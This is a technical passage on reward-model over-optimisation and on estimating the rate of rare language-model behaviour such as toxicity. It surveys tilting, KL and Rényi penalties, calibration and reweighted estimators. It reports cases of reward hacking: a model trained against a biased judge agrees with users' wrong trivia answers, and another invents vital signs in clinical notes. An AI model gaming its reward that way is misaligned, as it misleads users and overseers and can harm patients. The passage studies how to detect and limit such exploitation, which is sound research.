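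In the three-text example, the toxic share falls to 0.09% because the error depends heavily on the kind of text: only meaningless text receives it. If instead one text in a million of every kind received the error of 20, 31% of samples at λ = 1 would be toxic, the same as with a perfect score. Nearly all of the samples would be overrated, but toxic texts would be overrated as often as the others.

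Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The result requires the average of exp(λ × error) to be finite for every λ. The exponential distribution in the table is light-tailed but fails this condition from λ = 1 onwards, where no optimal model exists.

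They also show that even a slight dependence between the error and the true value can break the result. Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution. The scorer is exact for values outside the range from −1 to 1, but inside it makes normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then almost all go to mediocre texts with large errors. However high we set the threshold, the average true value of the texts above it never gets far beyond 1. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value, so the result fails only because the scorer is noisier about mediocre texts.

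### Tests of open reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real scores are heavy-tailed using two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because of one outlier. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, since a heavy-tailed error would normally make the total score heavy-tailed too.

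They also searched directly for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one they found scored only about 2.2, and Llama's probability of writing it was around e^-1340. A model that produced it in 1% of outputs would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. Keeping only the best of every 600,000 or so ordinary texts would produce the same divergence and raise the score far more. Nonsense found by search is often so improbable that even a very large reward error would not make up for it. Rare texts that the model could still plausibly write are more dangerous.

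These tests are reassuring only about moderately rare texts. A sample of 16,000 has a 1.6% chance of containing a text that occurs once in a million, so a scorer like the one in the three-text example would almost certainly have passed them.

### The objection that real scores are bounded

A model with a finite context window can read only finitely many texts, so every real reward model has a highest score. The average of exp(λ × error) is therefore always finite, so strictly speaking no real error is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues accept this, but call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well.

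The objection rules out the theorem's most extreme conclusion, an arbitrarily high score at almost no divergence, but it is little reassurance in practice. The highest score in the three-text example is only 20, and the tilt still fails completely at λ = 1.

Reward errors can do damage even when no score is extreme. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) asked a language model trivia questions after the user had expressed belief in a wrong answer. They allowed only two outputs, the correct answer and the user's, so they could compute the tilt exactly. The reward came from an automatic judge that favoured agreement with the user. The model's error rate rose from 3.1% without tilting to 37.7% at λ = 4. If all questions behaved alike, a score difference of about 0.7 in favour of the wrong answer would be enough to cause this increase.

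Checking the judge on ordinary samples hardly helped. After the researchers labelled 256 answers drawn from the base model and corrected the judge's scores for those answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of the sampled answers were correct. They also analyse a simple model in which the judge overrates rare bad outputs by a fixed margin. The judge's average squared error on ordinary samples is then proportional to the base rate of those outputs, so the judge appears more accurate when they are rarer.

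Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, study scores bounded between 0 and 1. They prove that mistakes among the highest-scoring answers matter most. Suppose a reward model ranks the worse half of the answers correctly but reverses the order of the better half. By their formula, the tilted model's win rate against the base model rises and then falls back to 50% as λ grows. If only the best tenth is reversed, the win rate ends at 90%, because the highest-scoring answers are still better than nine tenths of the others. Their analysis assumes that equally good answers get equal scores, which excludes cases like the meaningless text.

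Limiting the reward's range also has a drawback if the true value has extremes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades stocks. A capped reward would penalize a ruinous loss no more than a large one.

### The first measurements of over-optimisation

The decline in true quality was known before anyone linked it to heavy tails. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in models from the GPT-3 series in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the gold score.

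The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that depend partly on the size of the small reward model. According to the best-of-n formula, the entire gain is lost at four times the KL divergence at which the gold score peaks. For reinforcement learning, the multiple is about 7.4. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula on n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (10 nats).

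Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They distinguish two main causes of the fall in true value. The score contains noise, so selecting high scores partly selects for luck. Optimised answers also move away from those the reward model was trained on, which makes its scores less reliable. If the noise is normally distributed and independent of the true value, noise alone cannot explain the fall. If the noise and the true value had equal variances, for instance, half of any gain in score would be real, so the true value would keep rising.

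Kwa and colleagues had found light tails, which would also suggest no fall in true value if the errors were independent. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors in Gao's experiment depended on the true value, though OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones. One-in-a-million texts are unlikely to explain the fall under best-of-n, since even 60,000 draws have only a 6% chance of including one.

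Later work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and added exact tilting over 8,192 stored answers per prompt. Tilting and best-of-n gave almost the same results. The highest gold score that either could reach grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. A simple logarithm fitted nearly as well, and under either fit, a modest increase in the peak gold score takes far more data.

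### A penalty that reacts to extreme ratios

KL divergence permits rare exploits because it averages the logarithm of q(x)/p(x), which grows slowly even when the ratio is enormous. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace it with Rényi divergence. For order α > 1, this is

D_α(q‖p) = 1/(α − 1) × ln(average over q of [q(x)/p(x)]^(α−1))

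The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Higher orders give more weight to the largest probability ratios. In the earlier construction, raising the threshold from 1,000 to one million cut the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but increased the Rényi divergence of order 2 from 11.5 to 18.4 nats.

The theory describes a tail by a number θ, such that the chance of a score above x falls roughly like exp(−x^θ). A normal distribution has θ = 2, an exponential distribution has θ = 1, and any distribution with θ below 1 is heavy-tailed. The highest of n scores grows like (ln n)^(1/θ), which is √(ln n) when θ = 2 and (ln n)² when θ = 0.5.

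One of the paper's examples shows how to exploit this while keeping the KL divergence small. A sampler usually returns an ordinary text, but with probability 1/ln n it returns the highest-scoring of n texts. At θ = 0.5 and n = 1,000, this raises the average score by about 8, with a KL divergence of at most 0.59 nats. At n = one million, the average score rises by about 15, with a KL divergence of at most 0.74 nats. The gain keeps growing with n while the KL divergence stays within a fixed limit.

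When we limit the KL divergence, the best distribution is an exponential tilt. If we limit the Rényi divergence of order α instead, the best distribution multiplies p(x) by (r(x) − t)^(1/(α−1)), up to normalization, for texts that score above a threshold t, and gives all other texts a probability of zero. At order 2, the multiplier is r(x) − t, so it grows linearly with the score above the threshold.

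In the three-text example, with t just below zero, half of the samples are toxic and only 0.07% are meaningless, whereas the exponential tilt never gets beyond 5% toxic. The divergence of order 2 is then about 4.4 nats. A loose enough limit on this divergence still leads to failure. At about 12.4 nats, half of the samples are meaningless, and from 13.8 nats all of them are.

Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits how much the average score can rise, even with heavy tails. This rules out unlimited score inflation, but a model could stay within the limit and still gain no true value.

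Their experiments compare the two penalties in reinforcement learning. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and checked it with a stronger reward model that wasn't used in training. Since ordinary reward scores seemed to be light-tailed, they made the tails heavy by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign, which leaves the answers in the same order. With the 8th power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561.

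With these heavy-tailed scores and a KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, but the independent score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the independent score typically rose and then levelled off. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the scores gave the same pattern. Because the powers do not change the ranking, the collapse in the main experiment shows that the scale of a score can cause over-optimisation.

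The comparison does not fully separate the type of penalty from its strength. All the runs used the same penalty weight, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so the Rényi runs were under a stricter constraint. A heavier KL penalty might also have prevented some of the collapse. The independent score came from another reward model rather than from people.

In a final experiment, the researchers trained a model to exploit weaknesses in a reward model that can give high scores to nonsense. This time they did not make the tails heavy by hand. Under the KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores still grew heavier than that of a normal distribution, and the independent score again rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, the tail was lighter and the independent score levelled off. These scores come from the trained model's outputs, so they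 do not contradict the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found in ordinary text. A reward model can produce light-tailed scores on the text a base model normally writes and still give extreme scores to text from a model trained to exploit it.

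## Methods that limit reward exploitation

A Rényi penalty limits reward exploitation by heavily penalizing extreme changes in probability. Other methods choose the tilt strength more carefully, change the target distribution, correct the score with new labels, or lower the score where it is unreliable. Damping schedules are excluded because they correct a sampler that overshoots rather than a score that is wrong. Most of this work aims to improve models, where losing an unusual good answer matters little, but in a search for rare behaviour the unusual cases may be the most valuable.

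### When a stronger tilt starts to hurt

In the three-text example, the toxic share peaked at λ ≈ 0.64 and then collapsed. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study when such a peak exists. They prove that the average true value has at most one turning point as selection strengthens, so the value can keep rising, keep falling, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. They call the turning point in the last case the hacking threshold.

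The toy example replaces each text's score with its rank u among the base model's texts, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The true value is proportional to u^12 × (1 − u), which rises until u ≈ 0.92 and then falls to zero at u = 1. If the best possible text has a value of 1, a single random draw averages 0.19, best-of-12 averages 0.68, and best-of-80 averages only 0.32.

The theorem's "at most one peak" result does not hold for every bounded true value, although it is stated that broadly. Suppose one text in ten scores 1, one in 10,000 scores 2, one in a billion scores 3, and the rest score 0. Only texts that score 1 or 3 are toxic. The exact tilt then makes 84% of samples toxic at λ = 4.6, 17% at λ = 9.2 and 91% at λ = 13.8, so the toxic share has two turning points. For exact tilts and best-of-n, the result holds if the true value rises and then falls with the score, as in the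 toy example. Anyone unsure whether this condition is met should test a range of strengths rather than stop at the first decline.

### Soft best-of-n, best-of-Poisson and calibration

Soft best-of-n draws n texts from the base model and returns one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ r), where r is the text's reward. At λ = 0 it returns an ordinary sample, and for very large λ it becomes best-of-n. It is equivalent to importance sampling from the base model and then drawing a single text, so no value of λ helps when the batch contains no toxic text.

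Best-of-Poisson has only one setting, μ. It draws a random number n from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates n + 1 texts, and returns the highest-scoring one. Khalaf and colleagues show that if the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the result is almost an exact tilt, and its KL divergence from the base model exceeds that of the tilt with the same average score by at most 0.007 nats.

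The ranks of real scores are spread evenly even though the scores themselves are not. Tilting by rank has a different target from tilting by score, and it limits the influence of a text with an absurdly high score, because only the text's place in the order counts. In the three-text example, best-of-Poisson with an average of 231 draws returns toxic text half of the time and meaningless text 0.02% of the time, while a tilt by the raw score never exceeds 5% toxic. Best-of-Poisson needs about as many draws as brute force with best-of-n. Its KL divergence is about 4.4 nats when the scores are graded, compared with 2.21 nats for a yes-or-no score, because ranking also favours harmless texts that score almost as high as toxic ones.

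Khalaf and colleagues choose the setting with an algorithm called HedgeTune. Given a set of texts with both automatic scores and true values, it searches for the setting at which the average true value stops changing. For an exact tilt, this is where the covariance between score and true value reaches zero, the same condition that determined whether a stronger tilt raises the toxic share. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger but more expensive model to supply the true values.

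One experiment used 60,000 generated summaries of a single Reddit post and deliberately corrupted the score by reversing the order of the top-scoring ones. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around 50 draws onwards. A more realistic test used small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels flipped. The tuned methods reached the peak true reward in cases where it rose and then fell, and the best λ was zero where the small model was misleading throughout.

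Useful labels are hard to collect for rare behaviour because ordinary samples contain few toxic texts and almost none of the texts that exploit the reward model. Labelling steered texts sorted by score, as in the human check described earlier, takes less work, and the results also predict the toxic share at other tilt strengths. But calibration can only pick the best tilt for a given score. In the three-text example, even the best tilt produces little toxic text, so the score itself should be corrected.

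### Giving the base model more or less weight

Wang and colleagues add a second setting, α, which raises the base model's probabilities to a power:

p(x)^α × exp(λ r(x)), divided by its sum

Raising p(x) to the power α is the same as adding (α − 1) ln p(x) to λ r(x) in an ordinary tilt. With α above 1, the sampler gives more weight to texts that are likely under the base model. With α = 0, the base model's probabilities have no effect, and with negative α, the sampler gives more weight to texts that are unlikely under the base model.

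This is called tempering, and it can suppress garbled text. In the earlier example of a fluent and a garbled insult, the two became equally likely at λ ≈ 3 when the reward was the logit. With α = 2, the base model's odds in favour of the fluent insult rise from 1,000 to one to a million to one, and the two become equally likely only at λ ≈ 6.

The same squaring applies to well-formed texts. If two insults have equal scores and the base model gives one ten times the probability of the other, α = 2 makes it a hundred times as likely. Unusual insults almost disappear, and premise 1 no longer holds because the samples don't keep the model's own odds. Setting α to 0.5 would instead make unusual phrasing more common, but garbled text would then become as common as well-formed text at λ ≈ 1.5.

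Wang and colleagues fit α and λ together on 200 labelled examples. In one experiment, they used an image-and-text model that answered 63.4% of multiple-choice science questions correctly. They combined it with an artificial reward whose accuracy they could set, and tested the result on 4,041 other questions. When the reward was accurate, the fitted weights mostly followed it. As the reward became less accurate, performance fell to roughly that of the model alone. Below about 40% accuracy, the level expected from guessing, the fitted λ became negative, because a reward that reliably picks wrong answers is evidence against those answers.

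They also extend the formula to several scorers, each with its own weight. On school mathematics problems, one small language model wrote up to 200 answers and four models scored them, again with 200 labelled problems. With Gemma-3-1B as the writer, picking the answer with the highest combined score raised accuracy from 43.7% to 62.8%, compared with 59.4% for the best version of best-of-n. With Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, it gave no gain over best-of-n (84.3% against 84.5%).

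In their analysis of a simple Gaussian case, m equally good scorers whose errors have correlation η are equivalent to m / (1 + η(m − 1)) independent ones. Ten toxicity classifiers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the total above 2. This is a good reason not to expect much from combining classifiers that were all trained on Jigsaw's comments.

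The paper lists toxicity as a task still to try, but at a base rate of 0.3%, a random sample of 200 base-model texts has a 55% chance of containing no toxic text.

### Labelling what the tilt finds

The trivia experiment in the previous section showed that 256 labels on ordinary answers hardly improved a judge that favoured agreement with the user. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore ask which texts people should label. They consider every corrected reward within a chosen distance of the current one and, for each text, find the highest probability it would have under any of the resulting tilts. These maxima, scaled to add up to one, form the envelope distribution. This distribution gives a text high probability if some plausible correction would make the text common.

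The method comes with a bound. Suppose we correct the score with labels and then tilt by it. Compared with tilting by the true reward, the loss in average true reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, is at most

(λ/2) × C × V

V is the variance of the remaining error over the distribution we draw texts from for labelling. C is the largest factor by which a tilt between the corrected and the true reward makes a text more likely than that distribution does. If we label base-model samples in the three-text example and miss the error, C is about a million at λ = 1, because the tilt raises the probability of meaningless text from one in a million to 99.7%. The envelope minimises the worst-case C. The proof assumes that the true and corrected rewards both lie within the chosen distance of the current score. Dandapanthula and colleagues admit that nobody can usually verify this.

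Sampling from the envelope means drawing texts from the current tilted distribution and rejecting most of the common ones. In the simplest case, a text is accepted with probability 1 / (1 − q + q e^(λS)), where q is its probability under the tilt and S is the largest allowed difference between the errors on two texts. With λS = 12, a text with q = 0.5 is accepted about once in every 81,000 times it is drawn, and a text with q = 0.001 about once in every 160, so both appear about equally often among the accepted texts. Rejection becomes very slow when λS is large, and the alternative is to train a model on a reward with a bonus for texts that are rare under the tilt.

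On the trivia questions, 256 envelope labels cut the error rate from 37.7% to 2.1%, below the original model's 3.1%. Collecting a label for each of the 116 possible answers took about 450 envelope draws, compared with more than 14,000 draws from the base model.

In a second experiment, which is closer to real use, a small model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. A judge rewarded complete documentation, including vital signs such as blood pressure, so it also rewarded invented vital signs. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for a physician and labelled eight notes, and another model used those labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. The researchers then trained the small model against the new judge.

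| Source of the eight labelled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Base model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Much of this benefit doesn't require the envelope. In a comparison after half as much training, 29 of 192 notes had severe fabrications with base-model labels, four with envelope labels, and one with labels on plain samples from a model trained against the uncorrected judge. The envelope clearly helps more when a score overrates several kinds of text by different amounts. In a simulation with four bad outputs and undeserved scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5, labelling plain tilted samples repaired only the worst error.

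This approach suits a search for rare behaviour because it settles doubts about texts by having someone read them, but it can't distinguish rare harmful texts from rare harmless ones until they are labelled. With four bad outputs in each case, increasing the number of possible outputs from 5 to 17 raised the number of labels needed to remove most of the loss from 16 to 64. There are also far too many possible insults to label each one, so the correction has to carry over to similar texts, as the rewritten instructions did for the clinical notes.

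### Lowering the score when it is uncertain

Labels are expensive, so another approach is to distrust scores that are uncertain. Instead of a single number, we describe our belief about the true reward R of a text by a probability distribution b. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a pessimistic score by imagining an opponent who replaces b with a less favourable distribution Q but pays a price for moving away from it:

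pessimistic score = minimum over Q of [average of R under Q + (1/λ) KL(Q‖b)]

This is the earlier optimisation problem with the sign of the reward reversed, so its solution is also a tilt, this time towards low rewards. Q is proportional to b(R) exp(−λR), which gives

ln Q(R) − ln b(R) = −λR − ln E[exp(−λR)]

where E is the average under b. The average of this expression under Q is the KL divergence. When we multiply it by 1/λ and add the average of R, the terms with R cancel, leaving

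pessimistic score = −(1/λ) ln E[exp(−λR)]

Hahami and colleagues write β for 1/λ, so the score becomes −β log E[exp(−r/β)]. If the belief is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, then E[exp(−λR)] = exp(−λm + λ²s²/2), and the score is m − λs²/2 = m − s²/(2β).

The formula includes several older rules for combining scorers. As λ approaches zero, it gives the average score, and as λ grows, it approaches the lowest score. The Gaussian version can give too low a score when scorers split into groups. If eight of ten scorers give a text 10 and two give it 0, the exact formula at λ = 2 gives 0.8, while the Gaussian version gives −8, which is lower than any of the ten scores. The Gaussian version also depends on the variance, which is hard to estimate from a few scorers. With five, the typical error is about 71%.

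The paper reports no experiments, though it cites earlier work in which pessimistic combinations of reward models reduced exploitation. The formula helps only if the uncertainty is greatest where the errors are. If all the reward models learned the same mistake, their scores agree and the penalty is zero.

### The conflict between caution and discovery

Suppose λ = 1 and the beliefs are Gaussian. The last column reverses the sign of the penalty, which gives the optimistic score (1/λ) ln E[exp(λR)]. Hahami and colleagues derive this score by averaging the tilt's weight over the belief.

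| Text | Mean | Standard deviation | Pessimistic score | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless | 20 | 6 | 2 | 38 |
| Toxic, familiar kind | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Toxic, unfamiliar kind | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

Pessimism greatly reduces the share of meaningless text. With the base probabilities from the three-text example and only familiar toxic text, 21% of tilted samples are toxic and fewer than one in 100,000 are meaningless, compared with 99.7% meaningless when the mean was the score.

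Suppose that a tenth of the model's toxic texts are of the unfamiliar kind. Both kinds are equally toxic, but the pessimistic score rates the unfamiliar kind four points lower, below even the meaningless text. The tilt therefore multiplies the odds against the unfamiliar kind by e^4 ≈ 55, and its share of the toxic samples falls from 10% to 0.2%. Someone who read 100 toxic samples would probably conclude that the model never produces the unfamiliar kind.

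A stronger tilt makes this worse, because the penalty grows with λ. The tilt multiplies the odds of the unfamiliar kind of toxic text, relative to ordinary text, by exp(5λ − 4.5λ²), which peaks at λ ≈ 0.56. Above λ ≈ 1.11, tilting towards toxicity makes this text rarer than in the base model.

The scorer can't avoid this on its own, because it can't distinguish a new kind of insult from a new kind of nonsense if both are unlike its training data. The optimistic score ranks the unfamiliar insults above the familiar ones, but at λ = 1 nearly every sample would be meaningless. This is acceptable if someone reads the samples, since they could recognise the nonsense, correct the scorer and tilt again in a few minutes. It therefore seems sensible to use optimistic or plain scores to choose texts for reading, and to reserve pessimistic scores for results that nobody will check.

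### Penalising only the doubtful samples

GARDO, which He and colleagues developed for image generators, uses uncertainty to decide where to apply the KL penalty during reinforcement learning. It calculates an image's uncertainty by taking the share of the batch that the image beats on the score being optimised and subtracting the average share it beats on two other scores. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the first score but only 30% and 40% on the others has an uncertainty of 0.60. GARDO applies the penalty only to the most uncertain samples, about 10% of the total, and optimises the score on the rest without it.

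GARDO also rewards good images that differ from others in their group, and it periodically replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model. These resets matter for studying the base model. If every stage reached its exact tilt under an ordinary KL penalty, two stages at strength λ would be the same as one at 2λ, so the total strength would grow with each reset.

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write legible text in images. The table shows the results after 600 steps. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that they did not use in training.

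| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| KL penalty on every sample | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| GARDO without the diversity bonus | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.9 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

GARDO learned the task as well as training without a penalty did, and it kept the original model's quality and variety. The fourth row shows that the selective penalty and the resets account for only part of this. No theorem guarantees that the penalised samples are the ones with wrong scores.

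The method can also bring out rare outputs. In a toy problem, it found a high-reward cluster that had a tenth of the density of the other clusters under the original model. After training on images of one to nine objects, a model trained with the method drew exactly ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% for a model trained without a penalty and 1% for the original model.

All of this evidence comes from images, and the results may differ for text. The gate would also flag a new kind of insult that only the steering classifier detects, since the other scorers would rank it low. The consequences should be milder than under strong pessimism, because a KL penalty keeps such a text near its original probability rather than pushing it lower.

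### What each method assumes about the errors

| Method | What has to be true of the reward's errors | Effect on real but unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrating λ | Some strength gives good results, and the labelled texts include the errors | Keeps them if their scores are high enough |
| Tilting by rank | Badly overrated texts are much rarer than real cases | Keeps them if they rank near the top |
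| Tempering with α above 1 | Overrated texts are unlikely under the base model | Suppresses those with unusual wording |
| Envelope sampling | The true reward is within a known distance of the score | Puts them in front of a reader |
| Pessimistic scores | The scorer is uncertain where it is wrong | Suppresses them, more so as λ grows |
| Gated penalties | Other scorers disagree where the main one is wrong | Holds them near their original probability |

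None of these assumptions clearly holds for the toxicity classifiers. A sober news report about violence is fluent, fairly common and similar to texts that both classifiers may have learned to flag. Tempering would favour it, ranking would leave it near the top, and neither pessimism nor a gate would help if the classifiers agreed. Calibration and envelope sampling could expose the error, but only if the labeller, which was usually another model in the published experiments, can recognise that the report isn't toxic.

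## Estimating how often the base model shows the behaviour

A hundred toxic texts from a tilted model are evidence that the base model can write such text, but only once a reader has confirmed that they are toxic. The texts alone don't establish how often the base model does so, or that it practically never does. Even evidence that it can may mean little, since an exact tilt can raise the rate of a behaviour from 10^-60 to 50%.

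To support the second claim, we have to undo the tilt. With a yes-or-no score, an exact tilt multiplies the odds of toxic text by e^λ, so dividing by e^λ recovers the original odds. If half the samples are toxic at λ = 5.81, the base rate is 0.3%. But if an imperfect sampler reaches only 20% at the same λ, the calculation gives 0.075%, a quarter of the true rate.

The third claim is the hardest to support. If plain sampling finds no cases in n independent draws, the base rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A tilted search that finds nothing gives no such upper bound, because it may have concentrated on the wrong texts. The upper bounds on log Z described earlier don't help either, because they require an exact sample of the behaviour.

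### The reweighted estimator

There is a way to estimate the base rate that doesn't require the sampler to match the tilt. Let h(x) be 1 if text x shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The base rate P is the sum of p(x) h(x) over all texts. Multiplying and dividing by the proposal's probability q(x) gives

P = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

This is an average over texts drawn from q. We can therefore draw n texts from q and calculate

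estimated base rate = (1/n) × (sum of p(x)/q(x) over the cases found)

We divide by all n draws, including those without the behaviour. The estimate is correct on average for any q that gives a positive probability to every case the base model can write. However, we need to know q(x) for each text, which a trained autoregressive proposal provides. With resampling, we usually can't compute q(x), so we use the sampler's estimate of Z instead of the formula.

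The best proposal is the base model conditioned on the behaviour. Then p(x)/q(x) equals P for every text drawn, so a single draw gives P exactly. A strong tilt with an accurate yes-or-no score comes close to this proposal.

### One missed variety

The base model in this example writes insults 0.2% of the time and threats 0.1% of the time, so its base rate of toxic text is 0.3%. Both proposals keep the base model's proportions within each kind.

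| Kind of text | Base model | Proposal A | p/q under A | Proposal B | p/q under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.2% | 40% | 0.005 | 60% | 0.0033 |
| Threats | 0.1% | 20% | 0.005 | 0.01% | 10 |
| Harmless | 99.7% | 40% | not counted | 39.99% | not counted |

A typical batch of 100 texts from proposal A contains 40 insults and 20 threats, and the estimate is 60 × 0.005 / 100 = 0.3%, which is correct. A typical batch from proposal B contains 60 insults and no threats, and the estimate is 60 × 0.0033 / 100 = 0.2%. About one batch in 100 from B contains a threat, whose weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 10%. The average over many batches is therefore still 0.3%, even though nearly every batch gives 0.2%.

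A typical batch from proposal B would not reveal the problem. All 60 weights are equal, so the effective sample size is as high as it can be. Ten batches would probably agree to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, and B finds as many toxic texts as A does. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and warn that optimising a proposal to produce the behaviour more often can cause it, because the proposal may concentrate on the cases that are easiest to find.

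One safeguard is to draw some of the texts from the base model. If one text in ten comes from it, q(x) is at least p(x)/10, so no weight can exceed 10. This limits how much a single text can distort the estimate, but with proposal B the threats would still appear in only about 2% of batches.

### Proposals aimed at a narrower behaviour

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, measured how much a proposal can miss. Using a TinyStories model, they set up each method to find stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. The table gives the estimated number of qualifying stories per 100,000.

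| Threshold | Plain sampling, about a million stories | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Steered proposal of Angell and colleagues | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 4.5 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 28.5 |

At the lowest threshold, the two methods that use a proposal gave estimates about 60% too low because they had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The test puts these methods at a disadvantage, since in practice one could train a new proposal for that threshold. But a researcher who steers at λ = 10 and then reports how often the model is toxic in the ordinary sense makes the same mistake.

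The weighted ensemble samples every word from the base model. At intervals, it groups the unfinished texts by how promising they look and gives each group about the same number of copies, while keeping the group's total weight unchanged. For example, two promising texts out of 100, each with weight 0.01, might become 50 copies with weight 0.0004 each. The estimate is the total weight of the finished texts that show the behaviour, and it is correct on average whatever the grouping.

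On another prompt, about 1.2 stories in 100,000 qualified, and each run could generate 14,336 stories. Plain sampling with this budget would find no qualifying story in 84% of runs. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave an estimate of zero in 12.5% of runs, and the best version of the weighted ensemble did so in about 3%. The standard deviation of the estimates was 4.3 per 100,000 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 2.0 for the weighted ensemble, compared with 2.9 expected from plain sampling. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo was noisier than plain sampling, despite giving fewer zeros, because a few of its estimates were very large. The reference rate of 1.2 per 100,000 is uncertain because it comes from only 13 qualifying stories in about a million.

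### The rate of flagged text

When a classifier supplies h(x), the estimator gives the rate of flagged text, which can be far from the rate of the behaviour. With the earlier figures of a 0.3% base rate, 90% detection and 1% false positives, a perfect estimate of the flagged rate would be 1.27%. For a one-in-a-million behaviour and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the estimate would be about a thousand times the behaviour's true rate.

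Human readers can correct much of this error by checking the flagged texts and removing the false positives from the sum. Each confirmed text must keep its weight p(x)/q(x), because a simple count would estimate the behaviour's frequency under the proposal instead of the base model. In the example, the corrected estimate is 0.27%, which still leaves out the tenth of toxic texts that the classifier misses.

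Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, give an example of a score that measures the wrong thing. They asked how often a TinyStories model writes text that is very hard to read, and scored the text with a standard readability formula based on word and sentence length. Many of the highest-scoring texts were strings such as "Trurururu" that went on for dozens of syllables, which the formula treats as very long words. The model gave some of these strings a fairly high probability, so they are a real but rare behaviour of the model, but they are not difficult prose.

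Their estimator uses exponential tilts directly. They sampled from tilts of many strengths, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and combined the samples with ordinary ones. If a_k is the share of samples from tilt k, each text gets the weight

1 / Σ a_k exp(λ_k r(x)) / Z_k

where the sum runs over all the tilts and is entirely in the denominator. The base model's probability p(x) cancels, so the weight depends only on the score and the normalising constants, which they estimate from the same samples. This could be useful for masked diffusion, where p(x) is hard to compute, provided that the sampler reaches each tilt accurately.

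With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, the tilted samples included scores orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling could reach. But doubling the length of the sampling runs changed some estimates for the rarest scores by nearly 100%. Dorman and colleagues conclude that these estimates are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

### How well the estimates match known rates

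Angell and colleagues applied the reweighted estimator to safety-trained models with up to 14 billion parameters. As the proposal, they used the same model with its internal activations shifted towards harmful answers. For each of the 313 harmful requests, they compared an estimate from 1,000 reweighted samples with one from 10,000 ordinary samples. The two estimates generally agreed, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. However, they left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful answer, so the comparison provides little evidence about rates far below one in 10,000.

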